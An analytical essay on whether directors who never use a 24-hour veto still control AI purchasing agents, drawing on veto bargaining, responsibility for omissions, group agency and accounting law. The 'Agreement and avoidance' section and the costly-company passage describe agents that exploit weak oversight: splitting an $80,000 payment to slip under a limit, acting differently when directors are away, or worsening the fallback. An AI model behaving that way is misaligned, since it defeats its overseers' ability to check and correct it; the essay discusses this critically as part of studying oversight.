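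Anyone whose decisions never vary from the machine's scores zero, but the table suggests that this isn't a discovery about control. The directors in the first and third rows could be the same attentive people with the same habits, overseeing different agents. The directors in the second row are useless, yet they score higher than attentive directors who have had nothing to cancel. The measure also can't distinguish agreement from perfect opposition. A weapons operator who always did the reverse of what the machine recommended would also score zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the outcome.

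Part of the trouble comes from an assumption that Douer and Meyer acknowledge. Their model assumes that the system is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and they advise caution where it doesn't. But one of the main reasons to keep a veto is that the agents might get worse. Two quiet years correctly show that the directors had no influence on purchasing in that time, but not how much they would have after a bad update.

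The measure is more informative if we also calculate it for the bad times. After the update, the attentive directors score 18%, but the inattentive and disconnected directors still score zero, and in their case the zero does reflect a lack of control.

In their own application, Douer and Meyer model a weapon that sorts targets from harmless objects, with an operator who makes the final decision. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, a rational operator relies on it so heavily that the human share falls below 20%. At three times as good, the share is close to zero. It is higher if the operator and the designers disagree sharply about which mistakes are worse. In the model, the share is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or need only abort the bad ones. So keeping a human in the loop, even an attentive director, can make very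 little difference if that person has no information or skill that the machine lacks.

Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with an older one that gives each participant a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that participant's action decisive. The directors' failure to cancel a good order is already decisive, so *N* is zero and they score 1. But the inattentive directors also score 1, as does a hacker who could have blocked the order and didn't. For the same quiet two years, then, the directors score zero on Douer and Meyer's measure and the maximum on the older one, and neither score depends on whether they were paying attention.

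A third approach excludes the directors by definition. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat a human overseer as a source of answers that a program can consult. If the human can only stop the program, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring", because halting without a result doesn't count as a different result. Their example is a driver who can accept or ignore a suggested route but has no say in how the software plans it. The driver's role is quite similar to the directors' part in choosing suppliers. But when the agents are about to pay a bankrupt firm in advance, buying nothing is the result the company needs. Chiodo and colleagues also acknowledge that a human gatekeeper may be crucial for safety.

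### Control exercised in advance

Even if the directors don't control purchasing merely by being ready to intervene, an actual-sequence theorist can say that the humans control it through what they did before it began. Somebody chose the agents, wrote the policy and set the spending limits, and these acts helped to produce every order.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends a position like this for weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. The commander can also limit its range and running time, and set which signals it must detect before it fires. Borrowing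 a distinction from Sean Welsh, Wood says the important question is whether humans are in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, not whether they are in the "firing loop", where the machine carries out those rules.

This defends the inattentive directors better than saying they picked good agents two years ago, because a limit continues to constrain every order. Wood also argues that a person who is present can have less control than one who is absent. He calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided, and "will-offloading" if the user merely defers to it. Someone who approves whatever an AI adviser recommends is offloading their will, even though every final decision is formally theirs. By this standard, directors who set strict limits and then left purchasing to the agents might control it better than directors who read every order and always accepted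 the agents' reasoning.

But Wood requires the people in charge to understand the system well enough to foresee what it will do and to restrict it accordingly, and he excludes systems that go on learning after deployment. Directors who last looked at the system two years and several software updates ago would probably not meet these conditions.

A defender of the veto can also reply that earlier acts can't deal with cases nobody foresaw. Another of Wood's examples illustrates this with a smart thermostat that keeps an office feeling like 72°F to its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is dangerous for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood says the thermostat is under the owner's control even if the owner can adjust it only early in the morning. The owner simply forgot to plan for the visit.

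Suppose, though, that the colleague turns up unannounced at noon, so the owner hasn't forgotten anything. An owner who can reach the dial controls how cold the room is that afternoon, and one who has to wait until the next morning does not. Wood could answer that both owners control the *thermostat*. He says something similar about risky weapons, whose users control the tool but not everything that results. But the dispute about the directors is about whether the company buys the packaging, which is a result.

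The reply has limits, because a good rule covers many cases that the people who wrote it never imagined. A ban on paying more than $50,000 in advance would have blocked the $80,000 packaging order even if nobody had thought about that supplier. A veto is most useful against *kinds* of problems that nobody thought of. Suppose a supplier passes every check and its price is within every limit, but on the morning after the agents place the order, the police seal its warehouse because the packaging is contaminated. Capable agents might notice the news and withdraw the order. If they don't, attentive directors with a veto can still cancel it before the 24 hours are up. If the directors had relied on rules instead, they could only write a new one for next time.

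The 24-hour window is one of the limits that somebody set in advance, and all 240,000 orders actually passed through it, so Wood's argument gives us no reason to leave it off the list. Unlike a spending cap, though, the window protects the company only if somebody is watching.

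## How a veto can shape decisions without being used

The directors have cancelled nothing in two years, but their veto may still have changed what the company buys. Suppose the agents were about to use a doubtful supplier and chose another because they expected the directors to cancel the order. Then the veto affected an actual purchase, and even someone who thinks only actual events count should give the directors some credit. An anticipated veto like this changes behaviour because the decision-maker expects it. Pettit remarks that an editor can have the same effect on writers who try to avoid corrections.

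The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the general pattern the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who could think of only one occasion when public opinion had forced the office to change its policy. Friedrich thought public opinion had more influence than this implied, because officials asked themselves almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and so they rarely had to reverse one. He took even one visible reversal as a sign of much wider influence, but at the purchasing company there is no visible reversal at all.

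### The largest order that will pass

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how much a proposer must concede to people who can only accept or refuse. In the case it considers, officials ask local voters to approve a budget, and the law sets a fallback if they refuse. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives a version with a single veto-holder, which fits the purchasing company fairly well.

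Suppose the agents and the directors disagree about how many weeks of packaging to keep in the warehouse. The agents want 10 because the company told them never to run out, and the directors want 4 because storage is expensive. Each side knows what the other wants. The agents place one order, which the directors can cancel but not amend. If the directors cancel it, stock stays at its present level, the fallback *q*.

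1. The directors let an order stand if it brings stock at least as close to 4 weeks as *q* is.
2. If *q* is below 4, the highest level they will accept is as far above 4 as *q* is below it, which is 8 − *q*.
3. The agents want to get as close to 10 as they can, so they order up to 8 − *q* or 10, whichever is smaller.

| What the directors face if they cancel | Stock the agents order up to | Reduction due to the veto | Cancellations |
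|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks of stock (*q* = 2) | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 0 |
| An empty warehouse (*q* = 0) | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 0 |
| A two-week backlog of customers' orders (*q* = −2) | 10 weeks | None | 0 |

In all three cases the directors are indifferent between accepting and cancelling, and the model assumes that they accept. With a backlog, for example, 10 weeks and −2 weeks are each six weeks away from what they want.

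The directors want the same things and have the same working veto button in every row, but the force of their veto varies because it depends on what happens after they refuse. Romer and Rosenthal describe this fallback as a threat the proposer holds over the voters: "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat".

The veto also helps the directors less than it might seem to. When the warehouse is empty, they consider 8 weeks of stock exactly as bad as none, so the agents keep all the benefit of reaching a deal. Cancelling and waiting for a better offer wouldn't help. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that repeated offers produce the same result as a single one, provided both sides know each other's preferences.

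Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the model with a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will approve for the new one. Yet standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. The model also implies that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them. A refusal then leaves the voters with a modest service instead of none, so they are willing to refuse more proposals.

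The directors could use the same idea. If the company had a standing contract that kept two weeks of packaging in the warehouse, the agents would order up to 6 weeks' worth instead of 8, even though nobody had used the cancel button or changed its rules.

In the costly company, where a cancellation halts the business at a cost of $500,000, agents with aims of their own could go much further. They could place an order that wasted $499,000, and sensible directors would let it through. The agents may even be able to worsen the fallback. In Romer and Rosenthal's model the law usually fixes it, but purchasing agents decide when to order, so they could wait until the warehouse was empty. (A company can also make refusal more expensive without anyone intending it, by coming to depend on its agents.)

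### Why anyone ever uses a veto

In this model nobody uses a veto, because the proposer knows exactly what will pass. Cameron and McCarty explain real vetoes by dropping that assumption. Suppose the warehouse is empty and the agents aren't sure whether the directors want 4 weeks of stock or 2. Directors who want 4 will accept up to 8, and directors who want 2 will accept up to 4.

Ordering up to 4 weeks is safe, but it leaves the agents 6 weeks short of their ideal. Ordering up to 8 leaves them 2 weeks short if the order stands and 10 weeks short if the directors cancel it. If π is the probability that the directors are strict, ordering up to 8 leaves the agents 2 + 8π weeks short on average, which is less than 6 when π is below one half. In that case the agents will order up to 8, and the directors will cancel the order if they are strict.

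On this account, a veto means that the proposer misjudged the veto-holder, and a long period without one may mean that the proposer judged well. The more relaxed directors also have a reason to seem strict. They might cancel an order they find acceptable, hoping the agents will ask for less next time. One cancellation could then influence orders for years.

Gilmour, a political scientist, tested this explanation of American presidential vetoes against a rival one, in which Congress passes bills it expects the president to reject, to show voters how far apart they are. Vetoes of such bills should be easy to predict. According to Cameron and McCarty, Gilmour found that newspapers had predicted most vetoes, which favours the rival explanation. If Gilmour is right, the number of presidential vetoes reflects electoral tactics as well as disagreement, which makes it an even worse measure of the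 president's power. Purchasing agents have no voters to impress, so a cancelled order would more probably result from a misjudgement.

### Evidence from presidents and school budgets

The best-known evidence on anticipated vetoes comes from *Veto Bargaining* (Cameron, 2000), a study of how presidents use the veto to win concessions from a hostile Congress. *The Presidential Veto*, a later essay by Cameron, reports that presidents issued 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of the bills that Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. After a veto of a major bill, Congress often passed a revised version, and Cameron's analysis of the votes suggests that the revisions commonly moved substantially towards what the president wanted.

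Veto threats provide evidence about vetoes that presidents did not use. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) traced the histories of 443 bills. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them.

| Response of Congress to the threat | Bills | President signed | President vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way completely | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Made some concessions | 63 | 27 | 36 |
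| Made no concession | 33 | 0 | 33 |

These raw numbers exaggerate how often threats ended in vetoes, because the study included every vetoed bill of any importance but only a sample of the signed ones. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that Congress made some concession on 53% of threatened bills and the president signed them. The study covered only bills that Congress passed, so it missed any that a threat stopped from passing.

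A threat is still a public act, though, and the directors have said nothing for two years. Cameron points out that where threats are possible, silence suggests consent. Agents that noticed this silence might reasonably conclude that the current orders were acceptable, even if nobody had read them.

It is much harder to measure how far Congress adjusts bills merely because the veto exists. As Cameron observes, every president has had the power, so a direct comparison with presidents who lacked it is impossible.

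Oregon's school budgets allow a better comparison, because the state changed the fallback. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's proposal, spending often fell to a very low level or to zero. From 1987 to 1990, spending after a rejection stayed at least as high as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" made it much harder for officials to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Voters could refuse under both systems, but refusing did them less harm under the second. This is good support for the model, though a board supervising AI agents is very different from a school district election.

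### When the agent knows more

Unlike a president, who has a large staff to read bills, the directors may know far less about packaging than their agents do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if she is poorly informed and their aims don't conflict too much, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because some of the alternatives would be disastrous and she doesn't know which.

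Suppose the best supplier would save the company $100,000 a year, and the supplier that the agents prefer would save $80,000 on average. The agents always know their own favourite. When the directors investigate a decision they find the best supplier, and when they don't they accept the agents' choice. If they investigate 10% of decisions, the average saving is

0.1 × $100,000 + 0.9 × $80,000 = $82,000.

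Investigating 20% would raise the average saving to $84,000, and the extra $2,000 might not pay for the directors' time. If the agents' favourites were better and saved $98,000 on average, the same extra effort would be worth only $200. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal therefore investigates less as the agent becomes better informed and more trustworthy. The directors could lose real authority to good agents this way even if nobody changed the rules and the directors made no mistake.

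Aghion and Tirole also consider contingent delegation, an arrangement similar to the purchasing company's. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop the project later, but at a high cost. She does so only if she learns that letting it continue would cause a substantial loss, so her control still depends on getting that information.

Formal authority can be useful even to people who know little about the decision. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who knows that one of the possible projects would harm her but not which one. If the agent can provide evidence that she can check, she can refuse to approve any project until the evidence shows that it isn't the harmful one. Directors who know nothing about packaging could do the same by announcing that they will cancel any large advance payment that arrives without the supplier's audited accounts. The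 agents would attach the accounts, and the directors might never cancel anything. Somebody would have to check that the accounts were genuine, but that is much less work than judging the supplier.

The stock example shows how much checking an anticipated veto needs. Let *r* now be the probability that the directors stop an order that goes beyond what they would accept. If the warehouse is empty, the agents can safely raise stock to 8 weeks, or they can try for 10 and risk cancellation. The safe order leaves them 2 weeks short of what they want, and a cancellation leaves them 10 weeks short, so they gain on average by overreaching if 10*r* is less than 2, that is, if *r* is below 20%. If two weeks of stock remain, the agents can safely raise it only to 6 weeks, and they gain on average by overreaching if *r* is below 50%. A better fallback lets the directors insist on more, but they must stop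 overreaching orders more reliably to get it.

The agents respond to their own *estimate* of *r*, which may be wrong. In the disconnected company, the true value of *r* is zero because the button doesn't work. If the agents believe it works, they may hold back just as they would in the attentive company. The directors then have some influence through a veto that doesn't work, but they couldn't use it to block a purchase if the agents mistakenly bought from a bankrupt supplier.

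### Anticipation in an AI agent

Members of Congress anticipate a veto by thinking about what the president will accept. An AI agent could do the same, but two other processes could also make it behave as if it expected a veto.

The first is *instructions*. If the purchasing policy forbids paying more than $50,000 in advance, the agents can follow it without considering the directors, because whoever wrote the policy already anticipated what the directors would veto. If the directors change their minds, the agents won't respond until somebody rewrites the policy.

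A company could also *train its agents on past human decisions*, so that they learned to place the sort of orders that people had let stand. The purchasing record is poor material for this because it contains 240,000 orders that went through and none that the directors refused. Each order at least reflects somebody's judgement in the attentive company, but in the inattentive one, training would treat unread orders as approved, and the agents could learn that any order is acceptable.

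Finally, an agent may *reason about the overseer* while it works, using what it knows about the directors to predict what they will cancel. This is the closest to what Friedrich described and the quickest to adapt. If a new director objects to plastic, the agent can change its orders the same day. It can also change them when the directors are on holiday and less likely to cancel anything.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct and Nadella's essay mainly cover what happens when a person tries to correct or stop a model. Their requirements are sensible, because an anticipated veto stops influencing agents' decisions if the agents expect to get around it. But an agent could accept every cancellation immediately and still favour orders that it expects nobody to examine. Whether it does so depends on why it avoids cancellations.

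### Agreement and avoidance

An agent may turn down the failing packaging firm because, like the directors, it treats the likely bankruptcy as a reason not to pay in advance. Or it may only be avoiding a veto, because the directors would cancel the order if they noticed the likely bankruptcy.

Both agents make the same purchases as long as the directors can recognise every bad order. They differ when the directors would object to an order if they understood it but probably won't understand it. The agent that agrees with the directors still drops the order, while the one that is trying to avoid refusal has no reason to, and the directors cancel nothing in either case. The second agent might even disguise the problem by splitting an $80,000 advance payment into two payments of $40,000 so that neither exceeds the $50,000 limit.

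Agreement between the directors and the agents produces better results, but it is not enough to give the directors control. The directors also need a way to make the agents go along when the directors change their minds, or to stop an order that the agents get wrong.

Avoidance gives the directors some control through the veto, because the agents' orders depend on what the directors would refuse. But this control covers only problems the agents expect the directors to notice, and it disappears if the agents start hiding bad orders instead of dropping them. By Pettit's distinction, the directors would then have influence without control, because the prospect of a veto would change how the agents behave without making bad orders rarer.

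A company therefore has reason to want agents that agree with its directors, particularly about things the directors can't see. It needs the veto for when they disagree. Agents that only try to avoid being vetoed are a poor substitute, because they are least reliable on the matters that are hardest for the directors to check.

### What zero cancellations can mean

Cameron and McCarty conclude that it is "impossible to infer anything about the extent of veto power" from how often people use it. The warehouse example in the table below shows why. In each row, the directors want 4 weeks of stock and the warehouse is empty.

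| Explanation | What the agents want | What they order up to | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 0 |
| Effective anticipation | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 0 |
| Dead veto, and the agents know it | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 0 |

The number of cancellations is the same in all three cases. The orders differ, but we can infer the explanation from them only if we already know what each side wants. Someone who saw the agents order up to 8 weeks couldn't tell whether they had wanted 10 and held back or had wanted 8 all along. The explanations can also overlap, because agents may agree completely with directors whose button doesn't work. To estimate from a long period without cancellations how likely it is that a veto works, we also need assumptions about how often bad orders occur.

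A change in the fallback would reveal more than another year without a veto. If the company signed the contract that guaranteed two weeks of packaging, agents that had been anticipating a veto should cut their orders from 8 weeks to 6. Agents that agreed with the directors would still order up to 4, and agents that expected no veto would still order up to 10. Unchanged orders would be harder to interpret, because agents that had learned restraint from old instructions or decisions might not react to the contract either.

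## When not vetoing makes someone responsible

Each of the company's 240,000 orders went through partly because no director cancelled it. If an order turns out badly, having done nothing is a poor excuse for directors whose job is to step in. They would have a better excuse if they couldn't have stopped the order even by trying. Philosophers disagree about when that is enough to clear someone of responsibility.

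A failure to act is an *omission*. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) uses a very wide definition for simplicity, under which we are all omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. Under a narrower definition, people omit only what they had a duty to do or would normally have done. Directors who leave a bad order alone are omitting to veto it under either definition, because reviewing orders is their job.

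### The man on the beach

Most of the debate starts from Fischer and Ravizza's story of John, who can't be bothered to swim out and save a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have eaten him on the way.

John is responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying. But he doesn't seem responsible for failing to save the child, since he couldn't have. Swenson knew of nobody in the literature who disagreed (*A challenge for Frankfurt-style compatibilists*, 2015).

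Jones couldn't have avoided killing Smith either, because of Black, yet he does seem responsible. Fischer's early paper *Responsibility and Failure* concluded that people can be responsible for an action they couldn't avoid, but not for failing to do something they couldn't have done.

Frankfurt denied this in 1994. In his version there are no sharks, but if John had started to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have made him drop the idea. John never considers it, and walks on for his own selfish reasons. He couldn't have saved the child in this version either, yet he seems responsible. So something other than inability must excuse him when there are sharks.

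Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, proposes that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. This condition separates the sharks case, where intending to save the child wouldn't have helped, from Frankfurt's version, where it would have. If the person decided not to act, Clarke also requires that they are responsible for that decision and that they had the power to intend the opposite.

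Fischer and Ravizza, who later gave up the asymmetry, ask whether the outcome was sensitive to how John moved his body, assuming that nothing intervenes that didn't actually intervene. Their view differs from Clarke's when an obstacle or helper is waiting but doesn't intervene. The table applies both views to directors who knowingly leave a bad order alone, and its last two columns show whether the directors can be responsible for the order going through.

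| The directors' button | The same case on the beach | Fischer and Ravizza | Clarke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wire is already broken | Sharks are in the water | No | No |
| A saboteur would cut the wire if a director reached for the button | An observer would release sharks from a pen | Yes | No |
| The wire is broken, but an engineer would mend it in time | A biologist would lure the sharks away in time | No | Yes |
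| The button works, but an irresistible urge would stop a director from deciding to press it | An irresistible urge would stop John from deciding to help | Yes | Yes |

Clarke thinks Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies the third answer under their names, but they don't state it themselves. Clarke's answers are more convincing. If pressing the button is bound to fail, it shouldn't matter whether the wire broke last week or would break as the director reached out.

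Sartorio explained the difference between actions and omissions in 2005 by arguing that an action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, but an omission can't. Somebody who poisons a man causes his death even if another poisoner was waiting. John's staying on the beach didn't cause the drowning, because the child would have drowned even if John had jumped in. Since people are responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for one of its causes, John isn't responsible for the child's death.

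Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, objects to Sartorio's principle with a case in which lightning would have killed John as soon as he seriously considered a rescue. If John had been killed, he wouldn't have omitted to save the child, but the child would still have drowned. The principle therefore implies that John isn't responsible. Yet he seems just as responsible as in the case where an irresistible desire would have stopped him.

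### Swenson's challenge

Swenson had already used cases like these to attack Frankfurt's original argument. His 2015 paper moves from the sharks to a rescue in small steps:

1. Sharks in the water would have stopped John from saving the child.
2. The sharks are in a pen, but an evil observer would have released them if John had jumped in.
3. There are no sharks, but the observer is monitoring John's thoughts and would have given him an irresistible urge not to help.
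4. John saves the child. A benevolent observer would have given him an irresistible urge to do so if he had seriously considered walking on.

Swenson sees no difference between one case and the next that could affect responsibility. So if John isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible for the rescue in the last, which has the same structure as the story of Black and Jones. Defenders of Frankfurt usually say that Black is irrelevant because he didn't make anything happen, but the same is true of the sharks.

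In *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Cova (2017) replies that people can be responsible only for what they have actually done or failed to do. In the rescue, John saves the child. With sharks in the water, he doesn't save the child, but nor does he fail to save the child, in the sense of letting the child die, because he never had the opportunity. Cova would draw the line between the second case and the third, as Clarke does.

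Another of Swenson's examples raises a problem for Clarke's test. Black will take over only if Jones forms an intention to vote for candidate B. Jones votes for candidate A without any interference. Those who accept Frankfurt's argument will hold him responsible for voting for A. But Clarke's test implies that he isn't responsible for not voting for B, since he couldn't have voted for B even if he had intended to. This is hard to believe if Jones knew that voting for A meant not voting for B.

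We don't need to settle this to judge the directors. Swenson's chain of cases leaves three options: find a difference between two of the cases, give up the verdict that Jones is responsible, or hold John responsible even with sharks in the water. Only the last would make directors responsible for an order they couldn't have stopped. Swenson considers that option but prefers to give up the verdict on Jones, partly because the story with the sharks is more realistic and the judgement about it feels firmer.

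### The disconnected directors

In the earlier example, the disconnected directors saw the bad packaging order and pressed the button, which failed. Suppose instead that they see the supplier is about to go bankrupt but decide that cancelling the order isn't worth the trouble. They think they are permitting the order, but on Cova's account they aren't, because you can't let something happen if you couldn't have prevented it.

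The philosopher Alison McIntyre described a similar case, which Fischer discusses. A forest ranger has a duty to stop an approaching fire by starting a smaller one in its path. Out of laziness, and hoping in vain that the fire will burn itself out, the ranger does nothing. But the fuel tank in the ranger's truck has leaked and the matches are wet, so trying would have failed. McIntyre and Fischer agree that the ranger isn't responsible for failing to stop the fire, so adding a duty to act doesn't change the verdict reached in the sharks case.

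So the disconnected directors are responsible for choosing not to act, but not for the $80,000 loss. Directors with a working button who made the same choice would be responsible for both. When deciding whether to keep its directors, the company should treat the two groups alike, because they ignored the same warning signs for the same reason. It has to distinguish between them only when deciding whose choice caused the loss.

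People who are responsible for their own inability are an exception. Clarke adds this exception because of Sartorio's example of someone who releases sharks to make sure that nobody can be rescued, then stands by the next day while a child drowns. Directors who had the button disconnected because its alerts annoyed them would likewise be responsible for their inability. *Omissions, Moral Luck, and Minding the Epistemic Gap* allows for such cases by defending the asymmetry only for *direct* responsibility, which doesn't derive from something earlier.

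Directors who merely never tested the button are harder to judge. If they were supposed to test it every month and the wire broke a year before the order, they missed about 12 chances to discover the fault. If the wire broke only the night before, monthly tests wouldn't have helped.

In the inattentive company, nobody decided to let the order through. Clarke compares such omissions to forgetting to buy milk on the way home. You can be responsible for not buying it even though you never decided not to. If the shop had run out, though, you are responsible at most for not trying to buy it. The inattentive directors had a working button, so they can be responsible for the loss if they are responsible for not looking and could have foreseen what might happen.

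The costly company's directors also pass Clarke's test, because they could have cancelled the order by halting the business. They are responsible for letting it through, but with good justification, since the halt would have cost $500,000. Losing every employee who could have taken over the purchasing may be harder to justify.

### Failures that people share

Suppose the company changes its rules so that two directors, Ana and Ben, must both press a button to cancel an order. Both see that the packaging supplier is failing, but neither presses the button. Clarke's test seems to clear them both, since neither could have cancelled the order alone, even if they had intended to.

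Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, uses a case like this to argue that such an excuse fails. Two workers at a chemical plant must press buttons in separate rooms at the same moment to prevent an explosion. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. If neither were responsible, their two wrongs would cancel out, even though the plant exploded precisely because both behaved badly. Sartorio concludes that they share responsibility. Neither worker's omission caused the explosion by itself, but their joint failure did, and each is responsible for that failure.

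In her second version, a machine operates the other button, and it sticks. The remaining worker behaves as badly as before but isn't responsible for the explosion. Sartorio regards this as moral luck, in which circumstances outside a person's control affect what they are responsible for.

This complicates the verdict on the disconnected company. A worn wire is a mechanical failure, like the stuck button. But suppose a technician was supposed to repair the wire that morning and read a magazine instead. The order then goes through because of two human failures, the technician's and the directors'. By Sartorio's reasoning they share responsibility for the loss, although the directors did exactly what they would have done if the wire had just worn out. That is uncomfortable, but it seems better than excusing the technician because the directors wouldn't have pressed the button, and excusing the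 directors because the button wouldn't have worked.

A firm that supplied faulty purchasing agents might try a similar excuse and blame the directors for not catching the mistake. The legal theorist Andrew Simester holds that one person's failure to prevent a result can't relieve another of causal responsibility for it. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, thinks Simester hasn't yet shown that his view is better than the more familiar approach, in which a later intervening cause can defeat an initial finding of causation.

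### When silence amounts to endorsement

Directors can be responsible for an order without having endorsed it, as the inattentive ones may be. To endorse an order is to approve of it, or at least to accept it as one's own decision. Three conditions seem necessary before we can treat silence as endorsement:

- *Knowledge.* The person knows what the decision is and that others will take silence as agreement.
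- *Opportunity.* The person has enough time to object and can do so without a large penalty.
- *A recognised duty to object.* The person and the others involved understand that anyone in that position should speak up if they disagree.

The third condition explains why a passer-by who says nothing about bad parking hasn't endorsed it, while a driving examiner who says nothing may have.

Diplomats have a formal version of this, called the silence procedure. In March 2020, when the pandemic made meetings impractical, the United Nations General Assembly adopted decision 74/544, which let its president send draft decisions to all members with a deadline of at least 72 hours. If nobody objected in time, the draft passed.

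This procedure meets the conditions well, because each delegation gets the text, knows the deadline and has the job of objecting if its government disagrees. Even so, silence is a weaker sign of support than a vote in favour. A government may dislike a draft but not enough to be the one that blocks it, so its silence shows only that it can tolerate the text. A delegation that never opened the message hasn't endorsed anything, but the procedure still treats its silence as enough to adopt the decision.

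The purchasing company has a similar rule, but its directors have one day for about 330 orders, while a delegation has three days for a draft. The attentive directors can still endorse the orders they read, but the others endorse, at most, the general arrangement of leaving purchasing to the agents, and only if they know roughly what the agents are doing.

In the company where a veto means an expensive halt, the directors' silence is poor evidence that they approved of the order. An outsider can infer only that they preferred it to the halt.

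The disconnected directors show that endorsing an order differs from permitting it. If they read the order, think it is fine and believe they could cancel it, their silence expresses approval even though it has no effect. Endorsement depends on that belief, so if they knew the button was broken and had no other way to complain, nobody could infer anything from their silence.

### The directors' intention and the company's

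An order can be the company's decision even if the directors did not jointly intend it. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that an organization can have its own beliefs and aims if it forms them in a reasonably coherent way and acts on them. These need not match what most of its members think.

Suppose the company replaces its cancel button with votes. It cancels an order if a majority of the directors say the supplier is unsound, or if a majority say the company doesn't need the goods.

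| | Is the supplier sound? | Does the company need the goods? | Should the order stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither objection gets a majority, so the order stands, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Under its rules, this is the company's decision, but the directors as a group did not want it.

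List and Pettit set a higher standard for a *joint* intention. Each person must intend that they all pursue a goal together, intend to do their own part, and do so partly because they believe the others will do theirs. All of this must be common knowledge among them. A silence procedure can satisfy these conditions, because everybody knows that members agree to a text by keeping quiet.

The attentive directors divide the orders among themselves, so only one of them reads the packaging order. The other two can't have an intention about an order they have never heard of. All three jointly intend that the company should buy whatever passes this review, and the order expresses their collective intention only indirectly, through that policy.

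If the inattentive directors each assume that someone else is reading the orders, they don't even share a plan for reviewing them. They may jointly intend that the agents do the purchasing, but only the organization then intends any particular order. The directors can still be responsible for it, because people can be responsible for an omission without having intended the result.

### Whom people blame

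*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested how ordinary people assign blame when an AI system is under different kinds of human control, in two experiments with a total of 780 participants. Participants read about a hospital whose AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority, leading to a preventable death. They rated the moral responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

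In the first experiment, each of the 260 participants saw one of three arrangements. The nurse either had to authorise each decision ("in the loop"), intervened only when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no control once the system was running ("out of the loop").

Ratings of the AI system were about the same in all three arrangements. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether the nurse was in the loop or on it, but differed significantly when she was out of it. The gap was more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse, which is very large, and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board.

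The directors are on the loop, meaning that orders go through unless they intervene. These results suggest that people would blame them for a bad order about as much as if they had signed it, so replacing approval with a veto would probably not reduce their blame.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, combined the same three arrangements with a description of a system that either met or failed the tracking and tracing conditions. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the system failed the conditions. These effects were statistically clear but fairly small. After setting aside the effects of the other factors, they accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Ratings of the nurse and the AI system hardly changed.

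People may keep blaming the person nearest the machine even when others designed it badly. Chiodo and colleagues warn against scapegoating human overseers for failures they often can't control. They cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame and so protects a faulty system.

Surveys of this kind can help predict who will face public anger after a failure, and whether people will accept a company's rules about responsibility as fair. They can't establish who deserves blame, because most people could be wrong about that, or could be judging the nurse by her role rather than by what she was able to do. These experiments also varied the nurse's role and the system's design, but not whether her power to intervene worked. A useful follow-up would repeat them with an override that secretly fails, and ask separately whether the nurse is responsible for the death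 and whether she is responsible for not trying to prevent it.

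## How the law treats control that is held but not used

Legislators and courts, unlike people who rate blame in a survey, have to write down what they mean by control. Some legal rules use a *capacity test*, under which a company or person has control if they could direct something, even if they never do. Others use an *exercise test*, under which they have control only if they have used that power. Directors who have cancelled nothing in two years would find it easier to show that they were in control under a capacity test.

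### The owner who never votes

Accounting has the clearest capacity test. A company that controls another must normally combine the other's assets and debts with its own in one set of accounts. The international standard IFRS 10 defines when it has control. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012), which brought the standard into EU law, an investor controls a company if it has power over the company, its returns vary with the company's performance, and it can use the power to affect those returns. Power is the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect returns, and an investor can have it "even if its rights to direct have yet to be exercised".

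The IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2012) gives the example of an investor who holds 70% of the votes in a company and has never voted. A single shareholder holds the other 30% and votes actively. Unless there are other relevant facts, the investor with 70% has power over the company, not the active shareholder.

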